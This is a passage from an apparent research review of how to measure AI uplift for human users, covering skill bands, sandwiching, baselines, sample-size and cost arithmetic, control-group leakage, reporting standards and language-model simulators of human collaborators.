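A ceiling can explain why experts gain little but not why they get worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say AI suggestions may distract top agents or tempt them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Ni and colleagues think over-reliance is unlikely at Alibaba, because the top fifth of agents used the assistant less than half as much as the bottom fifth and were more sceptical of it. They suspect the assistant disrupted how top agents juggled several chats. When these agents used it, they spent about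 24% longer away in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation, after the assistant had finished. This evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers did not randomize how agents divided their attention.

The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to judge which advice to follow. Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they carried out different suggestions. A support agent can often send a suggested reply as it stands, and a bad one loses a single customer's goodwill. An entrepreneur who gets five ideas for her shop has to know which one suits it. Novices probably gain most when they can use the AI's output directly, and experts when they have to select from it. The brand task fits this pattern only partly, since even highly skilled consultants failed to notice that GPT-4's answer was wrong.

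### Skill at the task and skill with AI

A senior lawyer may be excellent at writing memos but bad at using a chatbot, while a trainee may be the reverse. If the seniors in the example had hardly used AI and the trainees used it every day, R's uplift of 2 points for seniors might reflect their lack of practice more than their expertise. To separate the two kinds of skill, an evaluator needs both experienced and inexperienced AI users in each group.

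Participants' practice with AI can change a trial's conclusion. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. One said that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another distinguished how well people do with today's AI from how well they would do with a newly released model after a few years of getting better at using AI, two questions that readers of these studies often confuse. Safety researchers usually want to know the second, but a trial with inexperienced users measures the first.

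One remedy is to train participants beforehand, but training can teach them how to get answers from a model without teaching them when to believe those answers. On the tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had been introduced to prompting scored slightly higher than those given GPT-4 without the introduction. On the brand task they did worse, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

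Skill with AI may also depend on non-technical abilities. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports that success with AI is linked to theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or intends. People who are good at this may notice sooner that the model lacks a piece of information. In the same study, people of lower ability improved the most with AI, though people of higher ability still achieved the best results with it.

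### Crowd pools, stratified panels and bring-your-own-human teams

The simplest approach is to recruit participants from a pool of crowd workers and assign them to models at random. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair, but only for the kinds of people in the pool. If this year's pool has more experienced AI users than last year's, average uplift can change even if the models have not.

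A stratified panel avoids this problem. The evaluator sorts people into bands, for example trainees and seniors, then randomizes within each band and reports the uplift for each. A buyer can then calculate the average uplift for her own staff. A law firm with 20 trainees and 80 seniors can expect an average uplift of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 points from R and 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 points from T, so it should choose T. In a test with equal numbers of trainees and seniors, R would have had the higher average. However, each band needs enough people to give a reliable result.

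A third design lets each competing team bring its own human. Suppose R's team brings a senior lawyer and scores 87, while T's team brings a trainee and scores 45. If they swapped people, R's team would score 60 and T's 95, so the first result mostly reflects who brought the better lawyer. Subtracting each person's solo score doesn't fix this. The senior gains 2 points with R and the trainee gains 15 with T, which makes T look more helpful, although the trainee would have gained 30 with R.

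Bring-your-own-human teams are more useful for measuring how much a skilled and motivated person can get out of a model. This matters for a safety test because a determined attacker would practise and choose her tools carefully. Testing a random sample of novices could greatly underestimate what such a person can do.

### Sandwiching

In a design called sandwiching, non-experts work with an AI and the evaluator compares their results with those of experts. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups. It knows more about the subject than the non-experts, but experts can still tell when it is wrong. Safety researchers use the design to simulate a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The non-experts have to get good work out of the model without being able to check it directly, and the evaluator uses the experts' results to judge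 how well they did.

A useful measure is the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the AI closes:

(non-experts with AI − non-experts alone) / (experts alone − non-experts alone).

For trainees with model R, this is (60 − 30) / (85 − 30), or 55%. With T it is 27%. The evaluator should also test the model alone. If R scores 70 on its own, the trainees close 55% of the gap but make the AI's work worse, which would be a bad sign for their ability to supervise it.

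Sandwiching needs experts who are more reliable than the model. Once a model outperforms the best available experts, nobody can confidently judge whether the non-experts were right to accept its answer, unless the answer can be checked another way, such as by running a program or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

### The vanishing baseline

All these designs depend on measuring what people can do without AI, which is becoming harder. In METR's second trial, many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. People who agree to work without it may also be out of practice. The post *cyborg evals* compares today's software engineers to modern steel, which is slightly radioactive because of the atomic tests of the 1940s and 1950s. Makers of some sensitive instruments salvage steel from older shipwrecks, but there is no similar supply of engineers who have never used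 AI, and the few who exist are unlikely to be typical.

This distorts uplift. In the post's example, a task took an engineer eight hours in 2024 and would take her 20 hours without AI now. If she needs four hours with AI, the same AI makes her twice as fast by the old baseline and five times as fast by the new one. The eight and 20 hours are hypothetical, and the post gives no data on how much slower engineers have become.

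The best evidence from the support agents suggests that using the assistant did not make them worse at working without it. When it broke down, sometimes for a few hours, agents still resolved more issues than they had before they got it. The effect was largest for those who had followed its suggestions most closely, so they seem to have learned from it. Programmers who hand over whole tasks to an AI may learn less than agents who read and send suggested replies. The evidence that people refuse to work without AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have become worse at working without it.

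The two baselines are also useful for different questions. An employer worried about an outage needs to know how today's staff would cope if the AI stopped working. An economist estimating what AI has added since 2022 needs to know how people would have worked if they had never had it. A new trial can measure only the first baseline, and only with people willing to take part.

### Comparing one generation of models with the next

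*Cyborg evals* proposes to do without the unaided group. Evaluators would compare people using the current model with people using the next one. In the notation of the production function, the result is

fₙ₊₁(K, L) − fₙ(K, L),

where *n* is the current model and *n* + 1 its successor. This equals the difference between the two models' uplifts, because the unaided score f(0, L) appears in both and cancels out. Nobody has to work without AI, and evaluators can write new tasks instead of relying on old human timings.

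The post recommends tasks that are hard for an AI alone but manageable for a person with AI, and that leave room for future models to score higher. Its suggestions include reproducing existing software, making forecasts, and running a simulated business to earn as much money as possible. It links to tests of these kinds and notes that none had published scores for people working with AI.

This method doesn't measure the total effect of AI compared with working alone. Suppose that two successive comparisons each find that the newer model cuts working time by 10%. If the first model made people take 19% longer than working alone, as in METR's first trial, people with the third model take 1.19 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.96 times as long as they would unaided, a saving of 4%. If the first model instead saved 20%, the third saves 35%. The comparisons between generations are the same in both cases.

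Comparing people who use one model with people who use another can make a helpful technology look useless. In Merali's trial with consultants and analysts, AI raised the quality of people's work by about the same amount whether the model was weak or strong. Comparing only the people who had AI would have shown almost no difference and hidden the benefit they all got from it.

Adding up results over several generations brings further problems. If each comparison has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the sum of four comparisons has a standard error of 6. People also have more practice with the current model than with a new one, which understates the improvement. For dangerous tasks, the method might never trigger an alarm. If each new model raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points, no single step exceeds a limit of 5 points, but after five models the rate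 has risen by 10. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this kind of drift a "boiling frog" problem.

Evaluators could reduce the drift by testing every new model against the same old one. This baseline would be arbitrary, and the developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the old model available. Estimating the total effect of AI would still require some people to work without it, at least occasionally.

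### What to report

A single average hides most of what a reader needs to know. For model R, a more useful report might look like this:

| Skill band | People tested | Score alone | Score with R | Uplift | Typical experience with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 18 months |
| Seniors | 40 | 85 | 87 | 2 | 2 months |

The seniors' small uplift may partly reflect inexperience with AI (see the last column). Evaluators should sort people into bands with a separate test before the trial starts. If they use the unaided scores from the trial itself, people who had a bad day will land in the lowest band, and some of their later improvement will be luck.

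An evaluator should use more than one number to describe participants' "experience with AI". In its 2026 survey, METR asked programmers separately how long they had been programming, using AI tools to program, and using AI agents. It also asked how much they would need to be paid to give up AI tools, which could help show how much they depend on the tools. The evaluator should also record any training participants received for the trial.

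The report should name the exact model version and list every tool the comparison group could use, even code autocomplete. If people declined to take part or withheld tasks because they might have to work without AI, the report should state how many did so and, where possible, their skill levels. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether senior workers gained little from AI or those who gained most from it did not take part.

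## Cost, sample size and recruitment

A report that gives uplift by skill band is only useful if each band has enough people to distinguish a real difference from chance. The number needed depends mostly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect, and leading models often differ by only a few points.

### Statistical power

Suppose that teams using one model would solve 30% of their tasks in the long run, and teams using another would solve 35%. In any single trial, luck will shift both figures. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. If each person does one task, the number of people needed in each group is

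n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 30% and 35%, the formula gives about 1,375 people per group, or 2,750 in all. Telling 30% from 40% takes only about 355 per group, because doubling the difference cuts the number to roughly a quarter.

Most trials are far smaller. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants. A trial that splits 110 people into two equal groups has 80% power only if the true rise is at least from 30% to about 56%. If the true difference is five points, the trial has about a 9% chance of detecting a significant difference. The observed gap would have to be at least 17 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true difference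 more than threefold.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses a stricter threshold, a p-value below 0.005, which raises the requirement in the example from 1,375 people per group to about 2,330. Without a good estimate of the likely effect, it recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. That takes about 170 to 300 people per group at the same threshold and 80% power.

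### Comparing two uplifts

If one laboratory measures the uplift of the first model and another measures the uplift of the second, each uplift is a difference between two groups. Comparing the uplifts therefore includes random error from four groups instead of two. For the same precision as before, each group must be twice as large. With twice as many groups, each twice as large, the total is four times as large, or about 11,000 people.

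A single trial avoids most of this cost by assigning people at random to the first model, the second model or no AI. The unaided score cancels out when the two models are compared, so 1,375 people per group are still enough. The group with no AI brings the total to 4,125 and is also used to measure each model's uplift.

The same arithmetic applies to testing whether AI helps trainees more than seniors, because that test also compares two uplifts. According to the guidelines, such tests need about four times the sample of a test for an average effect. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), for example, reports a simulation for a planned comparison of people's reactions to political messages from humans and from AI, some informative and some persuasive. With 1,800 participants, the simulated study had 100% power to detect the average effect of using AI, but 90% power to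 detect whether that effect depended on the type of message.

### Getting more from each participant

If each person works with both models, on a different task for each, differences in general ability mostly cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results, detecting the five-point difference takes about 690 people instead of 2,750. Each person does two tasks instead of one, so the total hours of work fall by half.

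Testing each person twice risks carry-over, in which the first session affects performance in the second. Suppose people pass 30% of tasks alone and 40% with AI, but those who start with AI learn something and then pass 36% alone. If half of the participants start with AI, the average unaided score is 33%, and the measured uplift is 7 points instead of 10. Alternating the order does not remove this error, because people learn less from working alone first than from working with AI first. The evaluator can check for carry-over by comparing only the first sessions, but then loses the advantage of testing each person twice.

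An evaluator can also give each person several tasks with the same model. But ten results from one lawyer contain less information than one result from each of ten lawyers, because a good lawyer tends to do well on all of them. If *m* is the number of tasks per person and ρ the correlation between one person's results, the *m* results are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, ten tasks are worth 2.7. The trial then needs about 510 people per group instead of 1,375, but they do 5,100 tasks. This saves money when people are hard to find and wastes it when their time is the main expense. No number of tasks per person would bring the group below about 410 people.

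Results also cluster by task. If everyone works on the same 20 problems, adding a thousand participants will not show whether the result holds for other problems.

Information from before the trial can further reduce the number of people needed. If a preliminary test has a correlation of 0.6 with the final result, adjusting for it removes 36% of the variation, so the trial needs about 880 people per group instead of 1,375. METR's programmers forecast their own task times with about the same correlation. The evaluator has to collect this information before assigning anyone to a group, since people's answers may change once they know whether they will have AI.

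Sequential stopping reduces the average number of participants by letting the evaluator end a trial early when the difference is clear. Checking the results twice at the 5% level raises the risk of a false positive to 8.3%, so both checks need a stricter threshold of about 2.9%. In the five-point example, with one check halfway, the trial would need up to 1,525 people per group but only about 1,170 on average. The method helps little if everybody starts together, as in an eight-week laboratory course, because nearly all the money is spent before the first results arrive.

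### What the participants cost

Online crowd workers are fairly cheap. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets $12 to $15 an hour on the recruitment platform Prolific, or $9,000 to $11,250 for 750 people who each spend an hour. The AI adds $200 to $400. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), 2,310 people on Prolific earned $9 each for a session that took a median of 46 minutes, which comes to about $20,800 before bonuses.

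Specialists cost several times as much. METR paid its experienced programmers $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. The next table applies these rates to one-hour tasks and the five-point difference.

| Design | People | Crowd workers ($12–15 an hour) | Specialists at $50 | Specialists at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models in one trial | 2,750 | $33,000–41,000 | $138,000 | $413,000 |
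| Two models and a control group in one trial | 4,125 | $50,000–62,000 | $206,000 | $619,000 |
| Two separate uplift trials | 11,000 | $132,000–165,000 | $550,000 | $1,650,000 |

These figures cover only participants' pay. They exclude platform fees, staff, training and grading, and expert grading can cost as much as the work itself. The first trial would cost $2.9 million at the highest rate if its tasks were as long as those in GDPval, which take about seven hours. But few evaluators need to detect a difference as small as five points. For a ten-point difference, the same trial with one-hour tasks would cost about $106,000.

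An automated run costs much less than most of these trials. In *CentaurEval*, the AI working alone used about 0.5 million tokens per task, or about 225 million for all 450 tasks. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Sonnet 4, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a full run would cost roughly $700 to $3,400.

The human part of the same benchmark was not much more expensive. *CentaurEval* paid its 45 participants about $40 each, or $1,800 in total, and spent another $480 on Copilot accounts. Almost any research group can afford a small test with students. Studies become expensive when they need to detect small differences, hire specialists, or repeat the test for every new model.

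### Finding the right people

Low pay rates do not help if the people who accept them are not the ones the evaluator wants to study. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed tested law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Studies of misuse are concerned with criminals or hostile governments, but evaluators have to use students or professionals with quite different motives.

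Outside firms can take over some of the work. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, used the data-labelling company Labelbox to find, vet and pay participants and obtain their consent for a study of people working with AI. The GIM team approved each person's profile and scored the answers itself, using the same partly automated method as for AI working alone.

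Evaluators also need to recruit more people than the formula gives. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, 7.6% of the 2,500 people who entered the study dropped out or ran out of time before the software could pair them with a partner. At that rate, a trial that needs 2,750 results should start with about 2,980 people. Losses before pairing do little harm to the comparison, but later ones can bias it, for example if the people who struggle most without AI are the ones who leave.

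### Nine problems and nine remedies

Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. Biology was the most common subject. The researchers described nine problems and nine remedies, and several of the remedies apply to more than one problem.

| Problem | How it can mislead | Main remedies |
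|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The study tests one way of reaching a goal and misses others | Shared task libraries |
| Control conditions | "Without AI" means different things in different studies | Conventions for baselines and control groups |
| Recruitment | The most relevant people are expensive or impossible to recruit | Natural experiments; AI agents for trying out a design |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in how well they use AI | Screening, training and sorting by experience |
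| Changing models | The AI is different at the end of the study | Fixed, labelled versions |
| Interference | The control group uses AI or learns from people who do | Monitoring, separation and blocked websites |
| Expectations | People know they have AI and behave differently | Statistical analysis afterwards; graders who do not know who used AI |
| Documentation | Developers keep important details secret | Advisory boards and restricted access to full reports |
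| Interpretation | Readers apply the result to other models or later years | Shared tasks and agreed baselines |

Only 16 of the 53 people Paskov and colleagues approached agreed to an interview, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews show which problems experienced researchers run into, but not how often each problem changes a result or how well the remedies work.

Model changes are the problem with the fewest precedents in other fields. One interviewee was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model under test began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches everyone at the same point in the study, the trial still fairly estimates the effect of having access to a changing product. If people start in different weeks, some do most of their work with the old version and others with the new one, so the result doesn't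 measure the effect of either version alone.

### Leakage into the control group

Another interviewee compared uplift studies with drug trials. Patients who don't receive an experimental drug usually can't get it elsewhere, whereas someone in a control group can open a chatbot in another window. This can greatly reduce the uplift a trial measures. For example, if 80% of the AI group and 25% of the control group use AI, the groups differ in use by only 55 percentage points. If AI raises the pass rate by 20 points for those who use it, the trial will measure an uplift of 11 points. Detecting 11 points instead of 20 takes about 3.3 times as many people.

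Evaluators can lend participants restricted laptops, block AI websites, or schedule the groups at different times. They can also offer an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to having used AI without losing their pay. But removing these people from the results may create a new bias, since they may have been struggling or may be unusually good with AI. The guidelines for randomized trials therefore recommend analysing people first by the group they were assigned to. Evaluators can then divide the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups, here 11/0.55, which recovers the 20 points. This works only if being assigned to the AI group affects people solely by making them use AI.

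Paying participants by results makes leakage worse, because it gives the control group a reason to cheat. But without that incentive, people may not try as hard as they would at work.

If only half of a class has AI, those students may also pass on what they learn from it to the other half. Evaluators can assign whole classes instead, but classmates resemble one another, so the clustering formula applies again. With 20 students in a class and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, the trial needs 2.9 times as many students as one that assigns students individually.

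### Uneven experience with AI

Random assignment balances experience with AI only on average. In a trial of 110 people that includes 22 experienced users, one group will get at least 15 of them about one time in ten. If experienced users gain more from AI, or do better work even without it, that imbalance can be mistaken for an effect of the model.

The guidelines recommend measuring participants' experience first and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, randomizing separately within each experience level. Giving everyone a short introduction can also reduce the differences in experience, but the trial then measures the uplift for people who have received one, so an employer who plans no training should leave the introduction out.

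### Models that change faster than trials

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) estimate that a study like theirs takes weeks to months, including procedure design and ethics review. Paskov and colleagues say that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years. Data collection itself can be quick. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* tested all 2,310 people in four days.

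Another model can take the lead before such a study ends. METR's second trial with programmers took about six months from its start to the published results. On GDPval, a different company's model took the top score within about seven months of the benchmark's launch. *CentaurEval* tested people with a model available in July 2025 and appeared at a conference a year later. One of the interviewees complained that reviewers ask for a newer model, which would require researchers to recruit new people and run the test again.

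How long a trial's results stay useful depends on the question. A ranking of two models goes out of date as soon as their successors arrive. Findings about how people work with AI, such as their tendency to leave out symptoms when they consult a chatbot, may hold for longer. Trials with many models, like Merali's with 13, can also show how uplift changes as models improve, which is a better guide to the next model than any single comparison.

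### Description or statistical power

Some researchers doubt that uplift trials in laboratories should aim for statistical significance. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. The procedure took three days, and each participant had two attempts.

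| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A laboratory test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

All three results favour the group with AI, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about half the time. An expert helped people who got stuck, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

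The researchers conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do at each step. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The long answers from o1 slowed participants down. A developer can act on such observations, which pass rates would not have revealed even with a thousand participants.

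A description of people using AI does not show what they would have done without it. A novice who succeeds by following a model's instructions might also have succeeded with a video, as three of the five people with only the internet did. Variation between people is a reason to test more of them, not to give up on testing. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that nobody currently uses these studies for a simple yes-or-no decision about a model. But when a regulator or developer does have to decide whether to release one, a description will not show how much the risk has grown.

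The proposed rule for choosing a sample size is also weak. It divides one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance of giving up calls for 100 people with AI. The aim is to catch a success that happens 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is different from the chance of success, and if the success rate were 1%, 100 people would produce no successes more than a third of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 300 people.

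The two sides differ less in practice than this suggests. The guidelines for randomized trials also call for screen recordings, chat logs and interviews to explain the results, and they treat p-values as degrees of evidence rather than as a pass-fail threshold. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are more informative. They propose that several organizations jointly run one or more large experiments, identify the steps where AI helps, and turn them into benchmarks that run automatically on later models. It would be sensible to watch ten people first, find out where they get stuck, and then design the large trial around those steps.

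### Reporting standards

Small trials are more useful if other researchers can combine them, and that requires consistent reporting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 recommendations. Researchers should publish their plan and name one main outcome before they start, then report the effect size, its uncertainty and any harm to participants. They should state who took part, which AI they had, what the control group used instead, and how long the study lasted.

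The guidelines also rank studies by how far others can check them. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. Higher levels require them to share their data and code, then to have an outsider verify that these are complete, and finally to have other teams repeat the analysis or the experiment. The developers admit that some teams will struggle to meet the guidelines, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

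*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report the results of chemical and biological knowledge benchmarks when they publish new models. A company should give the exact model version, the number of questions and the uncertainty of the score. If it compares the model with people, it should describe who they were, how it recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. The standard includes only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, although these need a standard at least as much. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that company reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

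### Making tests with people affordable

If 25 research groups each ran a median-sized trial with the same tasks and models, they would together have the 2,750 people needed to detect a five-point difference. Results are currently hard to combine because each group designs its own tasks. A shared task library would let groups combine their results and spread the cost of writing good tasks. It would need regular additions, since published tasks can end up in the training data of later models.

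Combining trials also requires the model to stay the same. Developers could guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study and label every change to the software around it. Researchers depend on developers for this, except with open-weight models, which they can store themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using shared testing platforms and hiring participants through specialized firms, as drug companies do for clinical trials. They also cite LMArena, a public leaderboard based on volunteers' votes, as evidence that crowdsourcing can work at scale. But those votes record which answers people prefer, and programmers' preferences in *The RealHumanEval* were a poor guide to how much a model helped them.

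Evaluators could also keep a standing panel of vetted people and call on them for each new model. They would pay for vetting each person only once, and each person's earlier scores would make later comparisons more precise. But panel members would become unusually experienced at being tested with AI. Evaluators could measure how much that experience affects scores by replacing a fifth of the panel each time and comparing the newcomers with the rest.

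AI companies also make cheap experiments possible when they release a product to some customers before others. If the order depends on server capacity or region rather than on how eager customers are, those still waiting can serve as a control group. The companies would have to share the data, and the customers would have to do work that someone can score.

The largest saving comes from testing fewer models with people. One way to do this is to use Kulveit and colleagues' three tiers of testing, which go from automated benchmarks to simulated partners to real people. They would reserve the full test for systems close to release and for fields where nobody has yet measured how human-AI teams perform. A developer with 20 candidate versions would pay crowd workers $660,000 to $825,000 for a five-point comparison of each version with the current model, but only about $33,000 to $41,000 to test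 just the finalist.

The weakness of this plan is that the first tier selects models by how well they work alone, so it may reject the version that would have worked best with people before they can try it. Developers could estimate how often this happens by occasionally giving a rejected version the full test.

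## Replacing the human collaborator with a language model

The middle tier of Kulveit and colleagues' testing plan relies on a simulated collaborator, a language model that takes the person's place in a team evaluation. In a test of legal memos, it would act as the lawyer, typing the questions, reading the AI's answers and handing in the memo. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which tests simulators on maths tutoring and document writing, reports that using them costs 3% as much as an evaluation with people. But the score is only useful if the simulator succeeds and fails where a lawyer would. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that no such "human simulators" are widely trusted yet.

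### How evaluators build one

The simplest method is to prompt a language model to play the human collaborator. The prompt specifies whom to imitate, what that person wants and which facts she has. For example, the model might play a trainee lawyer whose client has mentioned a broken boiler. A prompt can easily supply knowledge that the tested AI lacks, but removing knowledge is much harder, because a model trained on thousands of leases still has that information when it plays a trainee. Prompted simulators also have trouble keeping to the goal or profile they are given, according to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026).

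An evaluator can instead have the tested AI advise a weaker model that does the work. The weaker model's limits are real, so good advice can measurably improve its results. But its weaknesses may be very different from a trainee's.

The most demanding method is to train a model on transcripts of real people using AI, so that it learns their wording, their mistakes and when they stop asking. *ChatBench* shows why wording matters, using over 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o answered correctly in only 36% of these conversations. In 69% of them, the person's first real prompt was not a close rewording of the question. People often asked a related but vaguer question that left out information the model needed. A simulator that pastes in the whole question would miss the main reason these conversations failed.

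| Method | What it should preserve | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted persona | Goals, background and private facts | Ignorance, impatience and mistakes |
| Weaker model as worker | A real need for help | A person's particular knowledge and errors |
| Model trained on transcripts | Wording, mistakes and when people stop | Behaviour with tasks or AI models that the transcripts do not cover |

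### Teams made up entirely of models

In each of *CentaurBench*'s seven tasks, an assistant model writes advice for a weaker model, which then produces the finished work. The weaker model is the same throughout. A panel of language models compares the results in pairs, using criteria written for the task and without knowing which assistant was involved. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues ran everything ten times. They also had each assistant do the tasks itself, and found that the model that performed best alone was usually not the one that gave the best advice.

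The advice was often worse than none. On three tasks, the worker ranked higher without advice than with advice from any model. Across all seven tasks, only one model's advice helped on average.

These results are evidence about helping a weak model. A lawyer can ask what a piece of advice means, skip most of it, or reject a suggestion that contradicts something her client said. She might benefit from long instructions that would confuse a small model, or need more detail than the short hints that suit it. The results could understate or overstate how much the assistants would help people, and a different assistant might help people most. The judges are also models, and they may rate reports differently than an employer would. An evaluator could give people the same advice on one or two of the tasks and check whether the assistants rank in the same order.

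Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) also used no people in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*. They ran 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data, either alone or with one or two simulated humans. The agent and the simulated humans all ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. The simulated humans differed from the agent mainly in their instructions, which told one to concentrate on data analysis and the other on the research question.

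The agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one partner, and 0.63 with both. The researchers then had the members write down who knew what, and let the team decide which actions needed a particular member's approval. This raised the three-member team's score by 0.13, to about 0.76. The standard errors are around 0.05, so this is not clearly better than the agent's score alone.

A copy of the agent with different instructions adds no knowledge of archaeology, but the team still has to coordinate. The drop from 0.71 to 0.63 therefore does not show that a real archaeologist would make the agent's work worse. The comparison between the two ways of organizing the team is more informative because both used the same members. Somebody would still have to repeat it with people, who might find the approvals tiresome.

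The benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) also has no person in the team. In each of its 240 tasks, one teammate follows a script and causes a problem, for example by urging an unsafe shortcut. The other teammates are language models. Wu and colleagues score each of 18 models only on the tasks it can solve alone when given all the facts, so that a failure reflects poor teamwork. The best score was 82.2 out of 100, and models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points. Using a script makes the colleague equally difficult for every model, but it includes only the difficulties its author thought of.

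### Simulators tested against real users

*ChatBench* tested whether training on transcripts makes a simulator more realistic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 questions. It had to write the person's first message given the question, write the person's next message given the conversation so far, and finally choose the answer that the person chose, right or wrong. The researchers then had it discuss 159 new questions with each AI, ten times per question, and compared the accuracy of these simulated teams with that of real people on the same questions.

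| What predicts people's accuracy with the AI | Correlation, GPT-4o as the AI | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B as the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted people's performance with AI less well than the AI's solo score did. It made too few human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training fixed much of this, but with Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the solo score. A simple formula combining people's accuracy without AI and the AI's accuracy alone achieved a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63 on the study's questions, but it requires data from people working alone. Noise in the human data explains only part of the remaining error, since the researchers estimate that two samples from the same source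 would correlate at about 0.9.

The test questions were new to the simulator, but the two AI models were the same as in its training conversations. The experiment therefore does not show how well the simulator would predict people's results with a newly released model, which is what a developer would most want to know.

*SimulatorArena* gives a more favourable result. It draws on 909 real conversations, and its best simulators receive a profile of the user they imitate. Scores from these simulators had a rank correlation of over 0.7 with human ratings, 26% higher than with a plain prompt. But ratings measure what users thought of the AI, which can differ from how much it helped them.

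The largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' flights and orders and a language model normally plays the customer. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

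To compare behaviour, Zhou and colleagues measured how often each kind of message occurred among simulated customers (*M*) and real ones (*H*), and calculated

agreement = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

A score of 100 means that the two rates are equal. Applied to GPT-4o's messages, the formula gives:

| Share of messages | Real people | GPT-4o as customer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
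| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Zhou and colleagues combined many such measures with the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or people did no better, scoring from 46.9 to 67.2. Training seems to help most when the transcripts come from the task under test, as they did in *ChatBench*. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, some habits became more lifelike, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

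The simulators' ratings of the agent were also unreliable. GPT-5.1 rated it as far more humanlike than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed. These results come from one kind of work, and the human participants were themselves paid to play customers. Simulators might be more or less realistic in coding or medicine, though in the medical trial described earlier, simulated patients overstated how useful chatbots were.

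### Why a simulated partner is often an easy one

Simulated customers tend to give all their details at once and rarely get angry. A real customer might say at first only that she needs help with a return, and the agent then has to find out which order she means. If the simulator supplies the order number unprompted, an agent that asks good questions gets no credit for them.

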